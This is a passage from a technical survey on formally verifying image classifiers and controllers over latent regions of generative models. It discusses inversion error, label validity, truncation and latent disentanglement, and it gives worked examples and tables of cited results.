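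The results of Mirman and colleagues on head rotation have the same limitation. They certify a path between the reconstructions of a photograph and its mirror image, but neither the photograph nor its mirror image has to lie on that path.

### Encoders, gradient searches and hybrids

An encoder estimates the latent vector in one pass. A gradient search starts from a trial vector and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the generated image closer to x. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) describes encoders as faster and searches as more faithful. Another survey, *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025), explains that encoders often miss an exact inverse because they have to generalize to images they were not trained on. Hybrid methods therefore start from the encoder's estimate and improve it with a search.

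Wong and Kolter measured how much the search improves on the encoder alone. On rotated, scaled and shifted digits, their encoder gave an average squared error of 0.29. Fifty gradient steps from the encoder's estimate reduced the error to 0.11.

A search that fails to find a close vector does not prove that there is none. Suppose the generator makes a single pixel from a value z between −1 and 1. The pixel's brightness falls linearly from 0.6 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 0, then rises linearly to 1 at z = 1. The photograph has brightness 1. A search that starts at z = −0.5 moves left to make the pixel brighter and ends at −1 with an error of 0.4. A search that starts at 0.5 reaches the exact match at z = 1.

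To prove that no close vector exists, a verifier must show that G(z) is further than ε from x for every z in Z. This is feasible for a generator as small as the runway one, for which Katz and colleagues used verification methods to compute the nearest image. For a large generator, a developer normally has only the closest image that a search found.

Sometimes the error clearly comes from the search. In one comparison in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025), a search called ReNoise returned a completely black image because its gradients became unstable. In *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026), which studies a relative of diffusion models called rectified flows, correcting two standard searches reduced their squared error by roughly 25% and 30%.

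### How closely diffusion models and GANs reproduce photographs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, tested about fifteen inversion methods on 5,000 everyday photographs. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion, which runs its diffusion process on a compressed image and then decodes the result. Their main measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

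$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

so a higher value means a closer match. The brackets below convert each average PSNR to an approximate typical error, in steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

| Model | Basic diffusion inversion | Compression and decoding only | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.10 dB (50) | 26.75 dB (12) | 28.14 dB (10) |
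| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.80 dB (46) | 30.09 dB (8) | 30.72 dB (7) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 16.04 dB (40) | 32.28 dB (6) | 32.52 dB (6) |

Chen and colleagues call the middle column an upper bound on inversion quality, but their method beats it on all three models. The middle column uses the compressed image that the encoder produces, while their method searches for a better one, so the column reflects the encoder's limit rather than the generator's.

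The errors vary across the image. Chen and colleagues report that compression alone does worse on images with rich textures or text, which is a problem for verifying networks that read road signs. PSNR can also improve while detail is lost. When they adjusted the compressed image only to minimize the average pixel difference, the PSNR on version 1.5 rose to 29.16 dB, but the images became too smooth and lost much of their texture.

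Recent GAN results are harder to convert into a pixel distance. *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026) compares reconstructions of 100 real photographs of heads using a learned measure of visual similarity. All the methods gave realistic results from the original viewpoint, with similar scores. However, the methods used pivotal tuning, which finds a latent vector and then adjusts the generator's weights to fit the photograph. A certificate would apply to the adjusted generator, so evidence about the original generator's coverage would not be enough. A developer would also need a separate generator for each photograph.

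### A good reconstruction from the wrong latent vector

A small inversion error doesn't guarantee that the latent vector is suitable as the centre of a region. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, tested this on generated images, for which they knew the true starting noise. Their generator was DDIM, a form of diffusion that adds no fresh noise while it makes an image. Each step computes a less noisy image from a noisier one:

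$$x_{t-1} = m_t x_t + n_t\,\phi(x_t, t)$$

Here φ is the network's noise estimate, and m_t and n_t are fixed numbers. Solving for the noisier image gives

$$x_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - n_t\,\phi(x_t, t)}{m_t}$$

The unknown x_t is on both sides of the equation. Basic DDIM inversion replaces x_t on the right with x_{t−1} as an approximation. Fixed-point methods such as ReNoise put the resulting estimate back into the right-hand side and repeat. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 gradient steps for the first inversion step, where the basic approximation is worst, and a fixed-point method for the rest.

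For generated faces, the mean squared errors were:

| Method | Starting noise | Reconstruction | Image from halfway point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DDIM inversion | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.45 | 1.5 s |
| ReNoise | 0.88 | 0.00002 | 1.30 | 32 s |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.14 | 76 s |

If the estimate were nearly right, the point halfway between it and the true noise would give nearly the same face.

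ReNoise reproduced the faces almost perfectly from noise that was far from the true noise. Two unrelated draws of this noise would have an average squared difference of 2. Its halfway images were often corrupted, so a latent region around ReNoise's estimate that extended to the halfway point would include images that are not reasonable variations of the face, and the verifier might reject a good network because of them.

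Zeng and colleagues say that basic inversion recovers the noise better than fixed-point methods, but their results support this only for faces. On bedrooms, the error was 0.60 for basic inversion and 0.15 for ReNoise. ReNoise also had the lower error on churches.

For GANs, the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. The method trains the encoder together with the generator and discriminator, then restricts the search so that the latent vector keeps its meaning while matching the pixels.

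### Adding a norm ball as large as the inversion error

The most direct fix is to enlarge the region by adding the pixel disturbance used for the margin premise, with its limit ε set to the inversion error r(x). The enlarged region contains x if E(x) is in Z. In the road example, a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1 lets the two pixels differ by 0.2, so the proof fails, revealing the network's mistake.

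Real photographs require a much larger ball. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images of 512 by 512 pixels, so even the best typical error in the table, about 10 steps per pixel value, adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 35. A ball of that radius allows a 20 by 20 patch to change from black to white. A maximum-norm ball would need a radius of at least 10/255, and probably far more, because it has to cover the largest error in any pixel. Few useful networks would pass verification over either ball.

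The ball is also the right size only for x. If brighter light doubled the grain in the road photograph, each pixel would differ from the generated image by 0.2, so the ball of radius 0.1 would not contain the new photograph.

### Adding back the missing detail

A cheaper repair calculates what the reconstruction left out and adds it to every generated image:

$$G_x(z) = G(z) + \big(x - G(E(x))\big)$$

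The part in brackets is the residual. At z = E(x), the two generated images cancel and the result is exactly x. The residual is constant, so it adds no inputs to the verification problem. In the road example, the residual is (0.1, −0.1), which gives every image a pixel difference of 0.2. The verifier immediately finds that the network wrongly reports a crack.

The residual stays in the same place when the object moves. Suppose an image is a row of six pixels showing a white object with a grey mark in the middle:

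$$x = (0,\ 1,\ 0.4,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The reconstruction leaves out the mark, giving (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so the residual is −0.6 at the third pixel. Now let the latent vector move the object one pixel to the right:

| Image | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Real object after the move | 0, 0, 1, 0.4, 1, 0 |
| Generated without the residual | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Generated with the residual | 0, 0, 0.4, 1, 1, 0 |

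The mark should be in the middle of the object but is now on its left edge. Adding the residual increases the Euclidean error from 0.6 to 0.85. If the object moves two pixels, the third pixel becomes −0.6, which is darker than black. Clipping negative values to 0 would make the image valid, but the mark would still be missing from the object.

The residual is more reasonable for changes that don't move anything in the image, such as a small change in brightness, but it is still only approximate. If the light halves, the contrast of a real scratch roughly halves too, while the residual stays the same.

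### Giving the generator the photograph

A conditional generator can take the image x as input and learn only how the scene changes. Wong and Kolter argue that this avoids the usual blur of a VAE, because the model doesn't have to recreate the whole image. Their generator for rotated and shifted digits includes layers that move parts of the source image, so a mark can move with the digit. For a single photograph, x is constant, so conditioning on it adds no inputs for the verifier to split.

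This is probably the best of the four repairs when suitable data are available. It needs before-and-after pairs like those Wong and Kolter used. Their lighting pairs came from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Wu and colleagues warn that collecting such data can be expensive, for example when it means photographing the same street at different times of day.

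Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that x is in its own region. A developer still has to measure the distance from x to the nearest generated image, unless the generator has a setting that returns its source unchanged.

### Verifying the encoder as well

For a single photograph, E(x) is a list of numbers that anyone can compute, so the proof doesn't have to include the encoder. Including the encoder becomes useful when a claim covers a set of photographs, such as all images within a small pixel distance of x. A verifier could then prove a limit on the inversion error over the whole set and use that limit as the radius of the norm ball.

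This has taken a lot of computation even for small networks. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reports proofs about the reconstruction error of a VAE for handwritten digits, each of which took up to seven hours on one graphics processor. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a related certificate for image transmission, which proves that the reconstruction keeps a minimum quality over a stated range of noise in the transmitted code. Both kinds of proof limit the reconstruction error but do not remove it.

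Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid inversion error by making the downstream network read the encoder's output, so that f(x) = f_d(E(x)). A proof that f_d gives the required answer throughout Z then applies to every photograph that E maps into Z. The invertible encoding head of Hanspal and Lomuscio has a similar advantage. However, the developer has to train the downstream network with the encoder and can't verify an existing network this way.

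Their method for checking new photographs weakens this guarantee. For each tested latent coordinate, they combine the verified intervals around the training images into one range by averaging the lower ends and the upper ends, then extending each average outward by one standard deviation. Suppose two training images have latent values of −1 and 1, and each has a verified interval of 0.1 on either side. The lower ends average −0.1 and the upper ends average 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the combined range runs from −1.1 to 1.1. A new photograph with a value of 0 passes the check, although it is far outside both verified intervals. The check also ignores the untested latent coordinates. A developer who wants a guarantee for a new photograph has to confirm that its whole latent vector lies in a verified region, or run the verifier again around that vector.

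### Why equal latent radii allow different amounts of change

In a region of the form μ(x) + zσ(x), the spread σ(x) rescales δ for each photograph. Suppose one latent coordinate controls fog, and its σ is 0.1 for a photograph of a tunnel and 1 for a photograph of an open road. With δ = 0.5, the coordinate can move by 0.05 for the tunnel and by 0.5 for the road. Equal movements could still change the two images by different amounts, because the generator also takes the photograph as an input.

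The same latent radius can represent different amounts of image change in generators trained on different data. One standard deviation would produce a much larger change in a generator trained on dense fog than in one trained on light haze. The number of latent coordinates also matters, because a ball of a given radius contains a much smaller share of a normal distribution in eight dimensions than in one.

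The latent radius alone is a poor guide to how visibly an image changes. For handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter's model of rotations up to 45 degrees, combined with scaling and shifts, needed a radius of 14. Their models of pixel noise, which alters the digits far less visibly, needed radii of 28 and 29.

Wu and colleagues certified the same fog classifier with two generators. The average certified δ was 0.287 with the first and 0.194 with the second, although the classifier had not become less robust. Either the second generator made larger changes for the same δ, or its bounds were looser, and the two averages aren't enough to tell which.

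Translating the radius into visible change gives a fairer comparison. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their training method with a pixel-based one at the same verified error rate. Their method allowed variation of 20% of a typical latent value, about 95 times the 0.21% that the pixel-based method allowed. When they converted the variations to pixel distances, those allowed by their method were only 20% larger on average.

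## Realism and correct labels inside the certified region

A latent region wide enough to be useful may contain images that no camera would record and images that show something other than what the developer intended. How much harm these images do depends on how the downstream network responds to them.

Suppose a developer wants to verify that a classifier outputs "stop" for every image in a region meant to contain stop signs in fog. One latent vector in the region produces a red and grey smear that looks like no real sign, and the classifier outputs "no entry". The verifier returns the smear as a counterexample, but this is a false alarm because the classifier will never receive such an image in use. If the classifier outputs "stop" for the smear, the only harm is the extra work of bounding the network on an irrelevant image. A more serious fault occurs if another latent vector produces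 a clear picture of a no-entry sign. A classifier that reads this sign correctly then fails verification, while one that calls it "stop" can pass and receive a certificate that guarantees the error.

Unrealistic images can't invalidate a successful proof, because a property that holds for the whole region also holds for its realistic part. Label validity, as worded earlier, covers every image in the region, but applying the proof to real photographs requires it only for those photographs. An unrecognizable smear can therefore have a meaningless label without affecting that step, but a realistic image must have the right label.

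*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) shows a generated image of a handwritten digit that human judges rejected but the classifier still labelled as intended. Moving the latent vector closer to the average one produced an image that the judges accepted and the classifier got wrong. The correct label on the rejected image was therefore no evidence that the classifier would label the realistic one correctly.

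### A latent path from a 4 to a 9

A handwritten 4 with an open top becomes a 9 when the top closes. Suppose one latent number t controls the gap. At t = 0 the generator draws a 4 with a wide gap, and at t = 1 it draws a 9. People read every image up to t = 0.5 as a 4 and every image from t = 0.6 as a 9, and they disagree about the images in between. A developer starts from a real 4, copies its label to the generated images, and requires the network to answer "4" for all t from 0 to 0.8.

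Classifier A changes its answer from 4 to 9 at t = 0.55, so it matches human labels wherever people agree. The verifier rejects it and might return t = 0.7 as a counterexample. Classifier B changes its answer at t = 0.9 and gets a certificate. That certificate proves that B labels every image between t = 0.6 and t = 0.8, a quarter of the region, as a 4, even though these images are clear 9s.

A more precise verifier would not help, because the proof is already correct. Training could make things worse. If the developer responds to A's counterexample by training A on generated images labelled "4", A may end up behaving like B, and its certified share will go up.

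One repair is to let the required answer depend on t:

$$\mathcal{Y}(t) = \begin{cases} \{4\} & t \le 0.5 \\ \{4, 9\} & 0.5 < t < 0.6 \\ \{9\} & t \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

The verifier can treat these as three separate problems, and then A passes and B fails. Alternatively, the developer could end the region at 0.5. Either way, someone has to look at the images to find where the digit changes. With eight latent numbers, that boundary is a surface in eight dimensions instead of two points on a line.

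### Where the required answer comes from

For a region around one photograph, the developer gives every image in the region that photograph's label. This is safe if the change can't affect the correct label. A slightly darker 4 is still a 4, but changing a latent vector that controls handwriting can turn it into another digit.

With a conditional generator, the answer required of the network is based on the class or state requested from the generator. That answer is correct only if the generated image shows that class or state.

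A hand-written renderer computes the image from the state, so the label is correct by construction. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, wanted the same advantage with a learned generator. Their downstream network estimates a vehicle's distance d from a lane marking. The generator takes d and the vehicle's yaw angle θ as inputs, so the correct distance is known without labeling the image.

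They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator, which records the true distance and angle for each one. They reduced each image to 16 by 16 pixels, with the lane marking in white on black or the reverse, and trained a small decoder to draw the image from d and θ. They then divided a range of distances and angles into 400 cells and tried to prove, for each cell,

$$|f(G(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

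Their solver, dReal, handles sigmoid and tanh functions by splitting the inputs into smaller and smaller boxes. It proved the property in 218 cells (55%), and the analysis found counterexamples in 56 (14%). The other 126 remained undecided. The whole analysis took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once.

In a second experiment, they cut a gap of random width into the lane marking in about half of the training images, and a conditional VAE learned one latent number z for the gap. They used a different downstream network and allowed an error of up to 0.5 metres. Of 242 cells, they proved this bound for 89, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

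The second result is worse than it looks because the distances in this experiment ran only from −1 to −0.75 metres (negative values are to the left of the marking), so a network that answered −0.875 for every image would have passed in every cell. Either the trained network was poor in this range or the generator produced misleading images, and the counts don't show which.

Serrano and colleagues say openly that their notion of correctness is relative to the learned decoder. The simulator's labels are exact, but the decoder may draw the marking in the wrong place. If an image generated for distance d really shows distance d′, the error that matters is

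$$|f(G(d,\theta)) - d'| \le |f(G(d,\theta)) - d| + |d - d'| < 0.25 + |d - d'|$$

The proof therefore needs a limit on the drawing error |d − d′|. The reported structural similarity between the training images and the decoder's versions is 0.823, where 1 means identical, but this score cannot be converted into metres.

### When the image does not match the requested state

The latent vector z can also cause a mismatch. During training, the encoder receives the whole image, so it can store information about the vehicle's distance in z as well as information about the gap. The decoder may then use z to position the marking. If it does, changing z at a fixed d moves the marking, and d is no longer the right answer. Serrano and colleagues found that they had to limit the encoder's capacity, using hidden layers of only eight and two neurons, to keep the view fixed while z varied.

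A mismatch can also hide a real fault. Suppose the generator draws the marking 0.2 metres too far to the left and the downstream network places every marking 0.2 metres too far to the right. The errors cancel, and the verifier can prove that the network is exactly right on the generated images. On real camera images, every estimate would be wrong by 0.2 metres.

A developer can check the generator with another network, h, that estimates the state from the image. The competition's cGAN benchmark does this with the generator's own discriminator. Suppose a verifier proves that

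$$|h(G(s,z)) - s| \le \tau$$

for every requested distance s and every z in Z. If h's own error on these images is at most κ, the distance that each image really shows is within τ + κ of s. The verifier establishes τ but knows nothing about κ. The developer can measure h's error on real photographs with known distances, but h may make larger errors on generated images.

Shared training data weakens the check. If the sensor overestimated every training distance by half a metre, the generator, the checking network and the downstream network could all learn the same error and agree with each other. Training h on separately measured photographs would remove that risk.

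### How often latent searches change the label

The best evidence on bad generated images comes from software testing, where researchers build programs called test generators to search for images a classifier gets wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge images from five test generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image can be unrealistic. For example, a heavily edited picture of a dog may look artificial but still be recognizable as a dog.

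Two of the programs use generative models: Sinvad changes the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes values in the generator's first layers. Each search started from the digit 5 and stopped when the classifier's prediction changed. On handwritten digits, people judged 99% to 100% of the resulting images valid, but only 58% of Sinvad's valid images and 54% of Feature Perturbations' still showed a 5. On photographs of house numbers, 90% of Sinvad's images were valid, and only 9% of those kept their label. DLFuzz, which makes small pixel changes, kept the label in 99% of its valid handwritten digits but only 50% of its valid house numbers.

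In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran one search method with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, and recruited 364 people to judge the resulting images. The table covers the larger of their two initial step sizes. Each entry lists the number of images the classifier appeared to misclassify, how many of those both judges considered valid, and how many of the valid ones also kept the intended label.

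| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The searches produced 1,104 apparent errors, but only 363 were valid images with the intended label. Another 324 were valid images of something else. A developer who counted all 1,104 as classifier faults would have counted about three times too many. Better image quality reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Nearly all of the diffusion model's teddy bear images were valid, but the judges found that 36 of the 82 valid ones no longer showed a teddy bear.

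These rates apply to images that a search selected because the classifier's answer had changed, and such a search ends up near the boundaries between classes. A verifier's counterexamples also come from a search for wrong answers, so many of them are probably bad as well, at least when the latent region is wide. But the rates don't estimate how many images in the whole region have the wrong label.

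That share can be much smaller. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that edits existing images with a diffusion model. It reports that when people checked 300 images drawn at random from everything the method had generated, only one no longer matched its label. The method did less well on pedestrians in driving scenes, where people agreed on 13 images and found the pedestrian preserved in 11 of them. With so few images, the true rate of lost pedestrians could be as high as 41%. If a certificate required "brake" because the source photograph contained a pedestrian, it would require the wrong answer for edited images that no longer contained one.

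### Cutting off the edges of the latent region

A common remedy is to keep latent vectors close to the average, where generators usually produce their best images. Katz and colleagues noticed artefacts while analysing their first verification results, so they shortened the runway's latent range to ±0.8. The competition's runway benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses the same range.

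Merabishvili and colleagues studied a similar operation, truncation, in GANs that draw a requested class. It moves a latent vector w towards the average w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

For a verifier, this is the same as shrinking the latent region around its centre. With ψ = 0.8, a range of ±1 becomes ±0.8, which is the runway range. The share of the region lost grows quickly with the number of latent coordinates. With eight coordinates, shrinking every range to 0.8 of its width keeps only 17% of the region's volume.

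They mixed the latent vectors of two classes until the classifier changed its answer, much like the path from 4 to 9, and collected 25 such images for each value of ψ. Two people then decided whether each image was still a valid example of the original class. The last column is the average perceptual distance between the accepted digits, so a higher value means more variety.

| ψ | Accepted digits | Accepted CIFAR-10 images | Variety of accepted digits |
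|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 0.143 |

Truncation seems to help for digits, but with only 25 images per setting, the drop from 20 to 17 could easily be chance. Even at the best setting, the judges rejected a fifth of the digits. Variety also fell at the stronger settings, so truncation may remove real conditions along with bad images, which would reduce coverage.

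For the runway, the cut barely changed the recall metric and was justified because the images it removed were bad. But any decision made after seeing verification results is risky. A developer who removes the parts of Z where the network fails, without checking whether the images there are realistic, will eventually get a certificate. It is safer to choose the range by looking at the images with the network's answers hidden.

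### Sorting counterexamples into faults of f and faults of G

To find out what caused a failed proof, a person who doesn't know the downstream network's answer can label the counterexample's image:

| The person's judgement | Where the fault lies | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, with the required label | Downstream network f | Retrain f |
| Realistic, with another label | Required answer, or a generator G that ignored its condition | Correct the answer, shrink Z or retrain G |
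| Unrealistic | Generator G | Retrain G or shrink Z |

Each repair requires a new proof, because the verifier normally stops at the first counterexample and the region may contain others of a different kind.

People can check the labels of digits and signs by eye, but nobody can look at a 16 by 16 pixel image and judge whether a lane marking is 1.0 or 1.3 metres away. Serrano and colleagues point out that their counterexamples come with a distance and an angle, which software can use without anyone inspecting the image. A developer who relied on these values alone would attribute every drawing error by the generator to the downstream network. However, the developer can put the vehicle in the same state in the simulator and run the network on the simulator's image. If the network is wrong there too, it has a fault that doesn't depend on the generator. If it is right, the generator is more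 likely at fault, although the simulator's image may lack a feature, such as a gap in the marking, that caused a genuine error.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) automates a similar comparison. It uses a GAN to make simulator images more realistic, then discards an image if the network does better on the original version. The paper supports this filter by reporting that retraining on the remaining images improved results on real photographs, but says the filter may not be fully effective. The filter would be risky for verification because it would also discard cases where the network fails on a realistic texture or shadow that the simulator leaves out.

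### Checking labels after a successful proof

A successful proof consists of bounds that cover all of Z, so it doesn't identify any particular latent vector to inspect. False alarms at least alert the developer to a problem, but a region with wrong labels that the network happens to match produces no warning, so the developer has to search for such regions.

Automatic checks don't help much with this. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle, which pass each image through a VAE trained on the classifier's own training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs poorly. Overall, the checks matched human judgments 78% of the time. But among the images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, both checks accepted all 26 that people rejected. DAIV rejected 11 other images from these two programs, all of which people had accepted.

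The likely reason is that the generators and the checks were trained on the same kind of data, so a generated image has familiar textures even when it makes no sense as a whole. SelfOracle was also set very leniently, to reject only about one in 10,000 ordinary training images. A stricter setting would reject more bad images, along with more good ones, but it wouldn't fix the labels. A perfectly drawn 9 on the path from a 4 looks like the training data, so a check of this kind should accept it.

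People can judge labels, but they make errors too. Riccio and Tonella's pairs of judges agreed on the validity of at least 93% of handwritten digits from each program, but on only 68% to 76% of house numbers and half of Sinvad's ImageNet images. Both they and Maryam and colleagues left images their judges disagreed on out of their label counts, although it is doubtful that such images should have a single required label.

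Human audits usually cover a sample. In one described in *DiffGAN* (2024), three experts labelled shuffled images as valid or invalid without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers estimated the range of plausible validity rates for all the generated images by bootstrapping, which means resampling the labels many times. Bootstrapping fails when the sample contains no invalid images, because every resample then gives a rate of 100%. The limit of about 3/n used earlier for coverage is better in that case, and it also works for wrong labels if the images are a random sample from Z.

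Even a small share of wrong labels can matter, because the certificate covers every point. Suppose the 4 turns into a 9 only where three latent numbers are all in the top tenth of their ranges. That corner is a thousandth of the region, and there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 images includes none from it.

A targeted search would probably find a wrong label sooner. The developer can train a second classifier on separate data and search Z for images where its answer differs from the required one. People then label those images. If they agree with the second classifier, the required answer is wrong there, and the original certificate guarantees that the network makes an error. If the search finds nothing, the two classifiers may still share a mistake, but the developer has at least checked where a wrong label is most likely.

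## Giving latent directions a semantic meaning

A region can be described incorrectly even if every image in it is realistic and correctly labelled. Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier reads a sign correctly in every image made by moving latent coordinate 3 from −1 to 1, and the developer reports this as robustness to fog. If coordinate 3 also rotates the sign, the proof may not cover images where the fog thickens but the sign doesn't rotate.

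### What a fog coordinate has to do

Disentanglement means that one latent coordinate or direction changes only one real-world factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits it into two properties. A coordinate is restricted to fog, for example, if changing it changes only the fog. It is consistent with fog if the fog stays the same as long as that coordinate is fixed, even when the other coordinates change.

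Neither property implies the other. If coordinate 3 changes only the fog but coordinate 5 also thickens it, coordinate 3 is restricted but not consistent, so a low value of coordinate 3 doesn't guarantee light fog. If coordinate 3 alone sets the fog but also rotates the sign, it is consistent but not restricted.

A claim about one photographed sign in thickening fog requires a restricted fog coordinate, meaning that changing it changes only the fog. If the claim covers every image with a low fog coordinate, the coordinate must be consistent, meaning that images with the same value have the same amount of fog. Both claims also require a scale, because even a perfectly disentangled coordinate may have no known conversion to metres of visibility.

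Disentanglement is separate from realism and coverage. A program that draws cartoon signs, with one slider for fog and another for angle, is disentangled even though its images don't look like real photographs. A generator can also reproduce the full range of real images perfectly while each of its latent coordinates changes fog, angle and other factors together.

### Two latent axes rotated by 45 degrees

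Suppose a perfect generator takes two independent standard normal numbers, a for fog and b for pose. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new numbers are also independent and standard normal, because rotating a two-dimensional standard normal distribution doesn't change it. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to a and b, and run the first generator. Random draws from the two generators would have exactly the same distribution of images, so no number of unlabelled images could show which one a developer has.

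However, a certificate would differ, because varying u₁ from −1 to 1 while u₂ stays at 0 changes fog and pose together, each from −0.71 to 0.71. The region contains a foggy sign turned one way and a clear sign turned the other way, but no foggy sign facing the camera.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latent numbers with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the distribution while making every new number depend on every old one. This holds even if the numbers aren't normally distributed, because one can convert each to a normally distributed number, rotate them together, and convert back. A method that learns only from images can't distinguish the old numbers from the new ones, so its coordinates must be entangled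 with respect to at least one of the two sets.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and methods without built-in preferences. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for structure in real data, which might still lead some models to useful coordinates.

Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that developers shouldn't count on this. They trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the disentangled ones without labels. On average, the choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A developer who retrains a generator with a new seed should therefore recheck the names of its coordinates.

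### Where the names come from

A conditional generator gets its names from labels. In the decoder of Serrano and colleagues, for example, two inputs are the distance and angle that the simulator recorded. But even perfect labels don't make an input restricted. Suppose a generator takes a labelled fog density a between 0 and 1 and two unlabelled normal numbers, and sets

$$\text{pose} = z_1\cos(90^\circ a) + z_2\sin(90^\circ a), \qquad \text{brightness} = z_2\cos(90^\circ a) - z_1\sin(90^\circ a)$$

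At every fog density, pose and brightness have the right distribution, so the problem can't be detected from the labelled training data. But with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, raising the fog from 0 to 1 also moves the pose from 1 to 0 and the brightness from 0 to −1. This undermines a claim about one scene in thickening fog. It does no harm if the verifier checks every fog density with a ball of latent vectors around zero, because the ball gives the same poses and brightnesses at each density.

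Photographs of the same scene in different fog can help restrict a latent coordinate to fog, because everything except the fog stays the same. Wong and Kolter use similar pairs for lighting. Shu and colleagues show that a coordinate changes only the fog exactly when the remaining coordinates determine all the other factors, which same-scene pairs can enforce. Disentanglement also requires the coordinate to determine the fog, and fog labels can ensure this. If nobody has measured the visibility, people can record which of two photographs is foggier, although this ranking doesn't give the visibility in metres. These guarantees assume that every factor can be recovered exactly from the image, which is no longer true once the fog hides the sign's angle.

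Developers can also search a trained GAN for directions that produce a recognizable change, then look at the images and name the directions. The GAN needs no labels during training, but a name may not fit images that nobody checked. Text can also be used to choose a direction. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cite work that steers generated images with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A direction found with the phrase "a foggy road" could add lit headlights as well as fog if CLIP associates the two.

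*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* labels latent variables by the controller's actions instead of by features of the scene. These labels are useful for checking steering commands, but they don't identify which latent vectors represent fog.

When two factors are correlated in the training data, a model can mix them in the same latent coordinates. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, mostly on images with such correlations. In one set of simple scenes, the object's size was correlated with the viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on the strongly correlated version, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two of its coordinates.

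Träuble and colleagues also prove that if the latent numbers are independent but the real factors are not, a disentangled model fits the data worse than an entangled one, because it generates combinations that are rare or absent in the data. If a camera recorded fog mainly at dawn, changing a "fog" coordinate would probably also lower the sun. Training a generator to match the data more closely can therefore make its coordinates harder to name. Träuble and colleagues could separate the factors with a few labels after training, or with paired images during training.

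### AuditAI's specifications for pose, clouds and brightness

AuditAI, the 2021 framework of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, depends heavily on the names given to latent directions. A designer trains the network, an auditor verifies a list of specifications, and the user receives a sheet with the verified range for each specification. The proof starts from the encoder's latent vector and leaves out the generator, which is there to give the latent coordinates a meaning that people can inspect.

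Each specification starts from an image's latent vector, lets chosen coordinates vary by up to ε, and requires the correct answer throughout. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma L_{\text{spec}} + \delta L_{\text{gen}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second is the error under the worst outputs that the verifier's bounds allow, so reducing it makes the network easier to certify. The third trains the generative model. The bounds come from CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds, and they only have to pass through five fully connected layers.

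They tested the framework on four collections. For 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and for chest X-rays, the latent ranges represented general variation within a class. For faces and towers, they used published methods to find named directions in a StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. The face classifier detected glasses, and the tower classifier detected green vegetation. The table shows the percentage of test images without a certificate:

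| Direction varied | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face pose | 1 | 20 | 37 | 48 | 53 |
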